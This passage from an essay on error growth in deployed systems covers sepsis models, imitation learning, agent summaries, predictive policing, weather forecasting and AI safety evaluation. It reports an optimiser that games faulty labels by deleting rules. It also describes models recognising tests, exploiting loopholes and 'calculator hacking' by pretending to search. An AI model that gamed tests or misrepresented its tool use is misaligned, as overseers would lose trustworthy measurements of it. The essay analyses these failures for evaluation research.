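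The best-known figures about this model therefore reflect a badly chosen test as much as changed patients. Other studies give clearer evidence of distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 encounters, which found that accuracy varied among nine hospitals. Ranking scores in the published checks ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, although some of that range comes from differences in method.

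### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The company also pointed to favourable studies. In one, the University of Colorado's hospitals found the model more accurate than their existing warning score. Another, with 11,500 patients, linked Epic's system to a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

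The objection about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital had chosen 6. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more cases than the 67 percent it already missed. The ranking score of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. The favourable studies are harder to dismiss, because a model that ranks patients poorly can still beat an older warning score, or help by prompting staff to check patients more often. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

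Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its ranking scores were between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version therefore didn't show a drop from the developer's figures when used in hospitals. All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from tuning rather than the new design.

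The threshold still doesn't transfer from one hospital to another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that used Emory's threshold could miss far more cases than Emory does. Even with a suitable threshold, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

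### How one mistake leads to the next

The sepsis model scores each patient without controlling what happens next, but a system that acts step by step, such as a self-driving car, partly creates the situations it will face. Engineers often train such systems by imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car at the edge of the road. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the model has few examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

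Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the rate at which the model departs from the expert's action in situations the expert would meet, and let a task have T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a second spent off the road. In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake and loses every step from then on. If that mistake is equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

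ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's bound on the model's total loss is T²ε, which also covers the case where the mistakes cluster near the start. With an error rate ε of 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the bound is 10, so the model could lose the equivalent of ten steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be Tε, or 0.1. The model's error rate on recordings of the expert would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell which case applied by testing the model on those recordings.

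In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell demonstrated the problem and a remedy in a racing game. A model trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps from the same player didn't help. In their method, DAgger, the model drives and an expert says what to do in each situation it reaches. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat the process. After 15 rounds, the model no longer fell off the track.

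DAgger works because the data now include the model's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the model reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert would need five steps to get back on course, u is 5 and the example gives 0.5. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't help, u is as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. DAgger also needs an expert to label the situations that a partly trained model reaches, which can be expensive or dangerous outside a game.

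Later work suggests that copying the expert is often less fragile than the T²ε bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that even without corrections from an expert, total error can grow in proportion to T if the model applies the same rule at every step and trains with log loss, a standard penalty. This is consistent with the older bound. A recording twice as long also contains twice as many examples of the rule, so ε can fall by half, and T²ε then doubles instead of quadrupling.

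### Does reliability fall as p to the power n?

A simpler argument, often made about language models, is that a model which gets each step right with probability p will get n steps right with probability pⁿ. If p is 99 percent, the chance of getting every step right is 37 percent for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Since 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used a version of this argument to claim that models which write one word at a time can't stay correct over long answers.

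The arithmetic is the same as for a safety case in which every claim has to hold. It assumes that steps fail independently and, more importantly, that nobody can repair a mistake. Suppose instead that at each step, sound work goes wrong with probability e and the model repairs faulty work with probability r. Over a long task, the chance that the work is sound settles at r/(r + e). With e = 0.01, the chance that it is sound at the end is as follows.

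| Steps | No repair (pⁿ) | Repair chance of 1% per step | Repair chance of 20% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 95% |

A programmer who writes a faulty line can run the program, see the error message and fix it, and so can a language model with the right tools. For such work, the formula pⁿ greatly underestimates the chance of success over n steps that each go right with probability p. The chance of noticing a mistake matters at least as much as the chance of making one. The formula is more accurate for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and for mistakes that the model has no way to notice.

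### Summaries that lose information

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how earlier errors affect later steps in the work of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through long tasks. An agent's record of its own work eventually becomes longer than the model can read at once, so developers have a model replace it with a short summary. The agent then continues from that summary, with any errors or omissions it contains.

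The benchmark has 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work, each of which an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. The researchers stopped a successful attempt a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of 12 models summarise the record to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue from the summary. On average, the agent finished only 56.7 percent of the tasks. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5 percent.

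To see why the agents failed, the researchers used a language model to compare the summaries with the original records, and checked a sample of its work by hand. Among agents that stopped early with a wrong result, 92.5 percent had started from a summary with at least one error, such as a missing fact or a guess presented as settled. Among agents that ran out of permitted actions, the figure was 85.8 percent.

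These percentages cover only failed attempts, and the labelling model marked an error whether or not it affected anything later, so they don't show that bad summaries cause about nine in ten failures. If 85 percent of the successful attempts had also started from a faulty summary, errors in summaries would explain very little. Many successful attempts probably did start from one, because an average summary omitted or distorted about nine of the 28 items that the labelling model thought the agent would need.

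The drop from three successes in three attempts to 56.7 percent is better evidence of harm, because the agent, the task and the state of the files stayed the same. But the limit on actions may explain some of the drop. Each agent got only as many further actions as the original attempt had used, and more than 90 percent of the failed attempts ran out. Even an agent with a perfect memory might sometimes have needed a few more.

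The failures are consistent with agents trying to recover and running out of time. The agent tried to reconstruct lost information in 95 percent of the failed attempts where this was relevant. Agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary had left out something important. In principle, allowing more actions would let some of these attempts succeed, though slowly.

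Other agents did recover, and a short summary of a long, confused search can be a better starting point than the search itself. In one research task, the original attempt had gone through 145 rounds of searching without settling on a candidate, and it needed 49 more actions to find the answer. When agents started from a summary of that search instead, most attempts from 11 of the 12 summaries succeeded, and the successful attempts took a median of 14 actions. Only one summary named the article that solved the problem.

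The formula pⁿ also gets the effect of timing wrong. It implies that an agent that resumes three quarters of the way through a task should succeed more often than one that resumes after a quarter, because fewer steps remain. In programming, success did rise, from 64.0 to 86.1 percent, but in web research it fell from 52.9 to 34.6 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in where the agent's progress is stored. In programming, the agent's changes remain in the files. An agent that resumed late without any summary still finished 71.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.6 percent when it had the same few actions but started from the original files. In web research, progress exists only in the notes, so there is nothing to correct an error in them.

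### Tuning a system on a faulty test

Developers also increase errors when they tune a system to score better on a faulty test. Suppose a test has 20 cases and the reference answers to two of them are wrong for the same reason. Fixing one more case raises the score by 5 percentage points, but a change that makes the system repeat the mistake in the reference answers raises it by 10. A developer who keeps the change with the higher score will therefore keep the harmful one.

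*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this happened in a system that reviewed commercial contracts. A language model checked contracts against a company's rules, which were part of the model's written instructions. A second model, the optimiser, read the cases the first model got wrong and rewrote those instructions to raise the first model's score. Human contract reviewers provided the reference answers.

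The error began in the program that imported those answers. It marked a contract as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's own comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses required by law in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. When the reviewing model correctly flagged the missing clauses, the test counted this as a false alarm.

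The optimiser treated this correct answer as a failure and deleted the tax rules from the reviewing model's instructions. The score went up, but the model became worse at reviewing contracts because it no longer had those rules for any of them. If the company had used the test only once, the wrong label would have lowered the model's score by only one mark.

An optimiser can exploit errors in labels or tests without being designed to find them. In another of Wahi's projects, a model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser edited the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One edit replaced all the marking criteria with a placeholder. The model's answers then contained no ratings, so the testing software filled in a 3 each time. Because the experts' ratings were mostly near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.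 The software picked the instructions without criteria as the best version, and only a human check caught the mistake.

The usual safeguard is to hide some cases from the optimiser. In Wahi's largest set of contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. This is decent evidence that the changes weren't tailored to particular cases. But held-back cases can't reveal a faulty import program, because the program would have mislabelled cases in both groups. Accepting only changes that raise the score wouldn't have helped either, because deleting the tax rules raised it.

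Tuning does less damage when the wrong answers follow no pattern that new instructions could reproduce, or when someone checks the changes against answers from a different source. A lawyer who read the revised instructions would probably have noticed that the tax rules were missing.

Wahi's paper is one engineer's account of his own systems, tested on sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly in single runs. It shows that an optimiser can turn one wrong label into a lasting fault, but not how often this happens.

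### When predictions change the records

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named and formalised predictions that influence what they predict. In performative prediction, the source of the data depends on the model in use, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is fixed. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people will record after they start using a model with settings θ. Engineers who retrain on the latest records are therefore fitting the new model to data that the old one helped to produce.

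Suppose inspectors see the bridge model's predictions before they visit, and a higher prediction makes them more likely to report a doubtful mark as a defect. Without predictions they would record defects on 4 percent of bridges. With predictions, they record

recorded rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted rate

The agency's first model is trained on the old records and predicts 4 percent, and inspectors then record 6 percent. The next model predicts 6 percent, and inspectors record 7. The recorded rate then rises to 7.5 percent and continues towards 8. It stops rising there because inspectors record 8 percent when the model predicts 8 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its predictions match the records, although the bridges are in the same condition as when inspectors recorded 4 percent.

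If inspectors responded more strongly, with a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 0.5, each round would add more than the one before and the rate would climb until it hit a ceiling. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which retraining settles down if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the model's loss rises as its settings move away from the best ones. In the bridge example with squared errors, the multiplier has to be below 1. If inspectors never saw the predictions, the multiplier would be zero and the mechanism would disappear.

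### Two districts and one patrol

Predictive policing is the best-known example. Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur, sent officers there, and fed records of the crimes those officers found back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose a police department patrols two districts, A and B, and keeps an urn with one ball for every crime on record, coloured by district. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends its patrol to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crimes in the district without a patrol.

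Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, but the old records contain 60 crimes from A and 40 from B. The patrol goes to A 60 percent of the time, so on average it finds 60 percent of the new crimes there, and the new data seem to confirm the old imbalance. A's share will vary by chance, but it has no tendency to return to 50 percent.

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 20 percent of its days in A and 10 percent of its days in B, and that the records start with ten crimes each. The department might reasonably want to send two thirds of its patrols to A. The table shows what typically happens, ignoring chance.

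| Patrols so far | Crimes on record in A | Crimes on record in B | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 600 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 5,850 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| About 510,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The share passes two thirds and keeps rising, because district A's higher crime rate and extra patrols both add to its records. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually approaches 100 percent, however small the difference in crime rates. With one patrol a day, though, it would take 16 years to reach 91 percent. A real department has many patrols, but it would probably also change its software, staff or priorities in that time.

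Ensign and colleagues propose counting a smaller share of the crimes that patrols find in the district they visit more. When a patrol finds a crime in A, the department adds a ball for A with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols. When a patrol finds a crime in B, the probability equals A's share. If A gets 90 percent of patrols, the department adds on average 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 balls a day for A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for B. This two-to-one ratio matches the true ratio of crime, so A's share of the urn settles at two thirds. Crimes that residents report also weaken the feedback loop, since they don't depend on where patrols go, but the researchers find that these reports can't remove it without the correction.

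The evidence that predictive policing creates such a feedback loop in real cities is mixed. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a published version of one company's algorithm to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, and the company's customers mostly used its software for burglary and car theft, which victims tend to report. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared patrol areas chosen by the software with those chosen by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the three researchers had co-founded the company. A trial that compares individual days also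 can't detect a loop that builds up over years, or show whether the analysts' choices were already biased.

The sepsis model could be part of a similar loop. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and then be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after each hospital switched to the new version, which suggests the effect was small. But all four systems had already been using the first version, so the historical rates may include some of the same effect.

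Acting on a prediction can also make it false. If crews strengthen every bridge that the model flags, few of those bridges will fail. If engineers then retrain the model on failures alone, bridges of that kind would appear unusually safe, and the new model would stop flagging them. The agency can prevent this by recording which bridges it strengthened. To learn about the bridges that the model doesn't flag, it would also have to inspect a random sample of them each year. Those inspections would find fewer defects than inspections of flagged bridges, so an agency short of inspectors would be most likely to cancel them.

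## How far predictions can be checked against outcomes

Random inspections are the bridge agency's best protection against growing errors, because they show the true condition of bridges that the model passed. They are also the inspections that the agency is most likely to cancel. To correct a prediction, somebody has to compare it with what happened before the error has spread. Weather forecasters do this unusually well, although their errors grow within days.

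### Why weather forecasts have improved

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle. He typed in numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places, but the computer had stored six. The new run matched the old one at first, but within about two simulated months the two no longer resembled each other. Real forecasts also start from a slightly wrong estimate of the atmosphere's state. If a small error doubles every two days, it is 32 times as large after ten days.

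Weather forecasters limit the build-up of errors by correcting the starting point of their forecasts. Every six or twelve hours, a forecasting centre compares its latest short forecast with new measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. It then adjusts its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, giving more weight to whichever source it expects to be more accurate. Meteorologists call this data assimilation.

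The corrections can be modest. An error that doubles in two days grows by about 9 percent in six hours, so old errors shrink if each six-hourly round of measurements removes more than about 8 percent of them. If each round removes 20 percent, half of an old error is gone after 30 hours. Each round also adds some new error, but the total stays bounded.

This improves the next forecast, but it can't change one already issued for next Tuesday. On Tuesday, forecasters find out how wrong that forecast was, and they have thousands of such results to learn from every year. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

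Forecasters commonly measure the accuracy of weather forecasts by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal air-pressure patterns, where 100 percent is perfect. In the northern hemisphere, this rose between the early 1980s and the early 2010s from about two thirds to about 90 percent for five-day forecasts, and from under a half to about three quarters for seven-day forecasts. Much of the improvement came from better models and faster computers, but observations also mattered a lot. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere were clearly worse while most measurements came from land, and became almost as good as northern ones around 2000, once forecasting centres had learned to make good use of satellite data.

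Forecasters also compare their scores with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that tomorrow will be like today. A forecast has skill only if it scores better than the rule. In a desert, someone who predicts no rain every day will nearly always be right but has no skill.

Regular scoring doesn't improve forecasts if the forecaster has a reason to distort them. Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 percent of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so exaggerating the chance of rain helped the channel's business.

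Most released systems get neither frequent corrections nor quick scores. If the bridge model passes a cracked bridge, the agency may not find out for ten years, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. The developer of a chatbot has millions of conversations a day but no reliable record of which answers were false or harmful, so somebody has to judge them, and that judgement can be wrong.

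### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It warns that reliable safety testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, since measuring a storm doesn't change it, but AI developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result.

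*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which good test results didn't lead to real-world benefit. It sorts the causes into three groups. In the first, a test measures a proxy, and in the second, an average hides harm to some group. The hospital cost algorithm had both problems. In the third, a test measures performance at one moment when people need a lasting benefit. For example, students may complete more assignments with an AI assistant without being able to do more on their own. Some mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak and mixed.

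We can't estimate how often tests mislead from these 28 cases, because all of them are failures. That number would be alarming among 40 deployments but reassuring among 40,000. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they searched for cases or what they left out. They describe the gap as systematic, but showing that would require a sample that could also have included successes.

Several of the cases aren't failed deployments of generative AI. One concerns false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care, and another extends older research on memory to AI summaries. The finding that about 40 percent of programs from a coding assistant had security flaws came from a laboratory study in which researchers chose tasks where such flaws were likely. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Its table lists the Epic sepsis model as having high or reasonable accuracy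 in outside checks, but its introduction presents the same model as a failure.

The collection is still useful as a list of ways in which tests can fail. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what a person can do before and after using a system, including later without its help, and reporting the results separately for different kinds of user. This would show whether benefits last, but it takes months, and developers may replace the model before the results are in. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to save time, but concede that these may share the blind spots of the system under test.

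### Simulating a release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predicted how often a new model would misbehave, then checked the prediction after release. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and were stripped of identifying information. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others, so the results don't cover all uses of these models.

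To simulate a release, the researchers pick messages at random from conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off at that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then grades every reply for each known kind, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the prediction. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model.

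For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They tested the method on two earlier releases in retrospect. Most predictions for the three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude method could get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

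A fairer test is whether the simulation has skill in the forecasters' sense, so the researchers compared it with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The other alternative assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous release. The table shows the number of kinds for which the simulation's prediction was closer than each alternative's to GPT-5.4's real rate.

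| Change in the real rate since the previous release | Simulation beat the difficult prompts | Simulation beat the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Smaller | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It did better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning. But the developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't know in advance when to trust the simulation. The simulation was better at predicting direction. When a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. On the kinds that the difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the prompts.

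The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later test showed that the audit would have found it before that release. So the method could detect the behaviour in one model and still badly underestimate its rate in another.

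To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own release. The users and the model were the same as in reality, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment, including its imitation of tools such as the browser. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed. The fix should help with calculator hacking. But in some categories, the environment and the change in conversations had caused errors in opposite directions, so removing only one of these errors could make the predictions worse.

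The simulation also reduced the problem of models recognising tests. A detector labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of conversations from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The simulated conversations therefore look realistic to a language model, but another model could respond to cues that the detector doesn't use.

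A more serious weakness is that the same grader measures both the prediction and the outcome. The researchers validated their graders beforehand, but if a grader misses a subtle kind of deception, comparing the predicted and real rates won't reveal the error.

Outsiders can't repeat the study with OpenAI's private data, so the researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. In 64 percent of comparisons, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. An outside auditor could use this method to check a developer's claims roughly, but not to detect small changes.

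### What a test without failures shows

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. If the failure doesn't appear, the developer can still calculate how common it might be. Suppose that a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, a test with no failures would be less than 5 percent likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on p. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1 percent. To lower it to one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a failure.

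The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they detect only a share d, they are really counting detected failures, which occur at a rate of dp. The upper bound on p is then

3/(dn)

With 3,000 trials and d = 0.5, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.2 percent. The usual correction for a faulty judge scales up the observed failure rate, but that has no effect here because the observed rate is zero.

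The testers also have to estimate d, which they could do by planting 20 known failures and counting how many the check finds. If it finds 10, the best estimate is 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.3, which would make the bound 0.33 percent. Planted failures are also probably easier to spot than natural ones, because the people who plant them have to know what they look like.

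Independence and representativeness matter just as much. If the 3,000 trials are 30 slight variations on each of 100 situations, and the system nearly always handles all 30 in the same way, the test gives little more information than 100 trials would, and the bound is about 3 percent. If the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in use, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

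Safety engineers met this limit when airliners began to rely on software for flight control. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing could not establish so low a rate. By the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure.

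They also gave a more intuitive version. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, then on a simple assumption of prior ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

The system therefore has a 50 percent chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To be 99 percent confident that it will not fail in the next 1,000 hours, its owners would need to have already run it for 99,000 hours without a failure.

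Mathematical proofs about parts of the program and the record of similar products can also help. Independent arguments provide more support than one argument repeated, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that they could make up for the missing hours of testing. An engineer who is confident after a few thousand hours of testing that a program will fail no more than once per billion hours must have been almost as confident before the test began.

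The same problem affects AI systems that control machines. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours, which AI components cannot currently achieve. A developer who did achieve it would need 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate it. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to accumulate those hours, and a major software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant. Developers could gather that much evidence only by putting the system into use, and people around the vehicles would bear the risk while they did so.

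### Failure types that nobody has seen

A developer who finds a failure can often fix it or plan for it, so the number of failures found may matter less than the chance of meeting a new kind. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The usual solution, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, is to count the species seen exactly once and divide by the number of animals caught. If 1,000 test sessions include 40 types of failure that occurred only once, the chance that the next session will show a new type is about 4 percent. The reasoning is that if we set aside any one session and compare it with the other 999, it would show a new type only if its failure occurred in no other session, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 sessions.

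Developers can misuse this estimate by checking it after every session and stopping as soon as it looks low enough, since it will sometimes be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often developers check it.

The method resembles a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure type is below some limit, say 10 percent. In one version of the bet, the money grows by 5 percent after each session without a new type and shrinks by 45 percent after each session with one. As long as the true chance is 10 percent or more, the gambler expects to break even at best, and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, the developer can stop testing. The full method averages over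 bets of different sizes and starting times, because many new types appear early and would ruin a gambler who started immediately.

Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions of programmers working with AI coding agents. Language models identified the failures and sorted them into 538 types. The developer needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of seeing a new type in the next session was below 10 percent. About 30 sessions could have been enough if no new types had appeared, but there were so many rare types that the true chance started at about 15 percent and fell slowly.

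The researchers treated the labels on all 3,045 of those sessions as correct. When they instead used cheaper, imperfect labels and checked only some of them, one version of the method needed 896 correct labels on average, but 8,943 sessions. This is worthwhile if sessions cost little and expert reviewers cost a lot.

The bound also holds when the test sessions differ from real use, but only if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of task is in the test than in real use, which developers often don't know before a release. The method also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. A new way of misnaming a file and a new way of deleting a customer's database each count as one type. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

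### Can one grave error defeat a good record?

Philosophers disagree about what it means to call an algorithm reliable. If a face-recognition program correctly identifies thousands of suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime, its success rate hardly changes. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, so an expert witness could go on trusting the program.

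Paul Humphreys objected to this in a talk in 2020. He argued that the severity of errors matters as well as their number, and that a few "statistically insignificant but serious errors" can defeat a claim to knowledge. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real challenge, but denies that a single grave error must end our trust. For him, it depends on the cause:

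- If the error was a random glitch, the program may still be reliable. Durán suggests running it again under similar conditions, because the same grave error is very unlikely to occur twice by chance.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began to wear masks during the pandemic, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program.
- If people trusted the program for a bad reason, they should replace that reason with a better one. His example is a program that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces with about 95 percent accuracy, but had no theory of crime behind it.
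- If a necessary check was missing, experts should examine the result and may overrule it. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

Running the program again is the weakest suggestion. Most software gives the same output for the same input, so nearly every mistake will recur, even one that affects only one input in a million. A second run can rule out a hardware glitch, but it doesn't show how many other cases are affected. Sometimes a second run is impossible. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight because software from Ariane 4 couldn't store a number as large as the new rocket's horizontal speed. When one of Durán's reviewers raised this case, he replied that people had trusted the software for the wrong reason, which seems right because the software's good record came from a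 different rocket. He also concedes that his conditions probably don't cover every case.

Part of the dispute depends on how strong the original claim was. Suppose a program makes one grave error in 3,000 representative trials. The 95 percent upper bound on its rate of grave errors is then 0.16 percent, compared with 0.10 percent if there had been none. A claim that such errors happen less than once in 500 uses could still stand. But if the claimed rate was one in a million, the chance of seeing any grave errors in 3,000 trials would be only 0.3 percent if the claim were true, so it is very hard to believe. Humphreys is therefore right about the strong claims made for safety-critical systems, while Durán's patience is reasonable for more modest ones.

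An overall success rate isn't enough to judge the model, because it counts grave and trivial errors equally. The bridge agency could separately count how many bridges close to collapse the model missed. One such miss in 3,000 inspections might not justify scrapping the model, but it would justify finding out why the model missed that bridge and scanning every other bridge of the same design.
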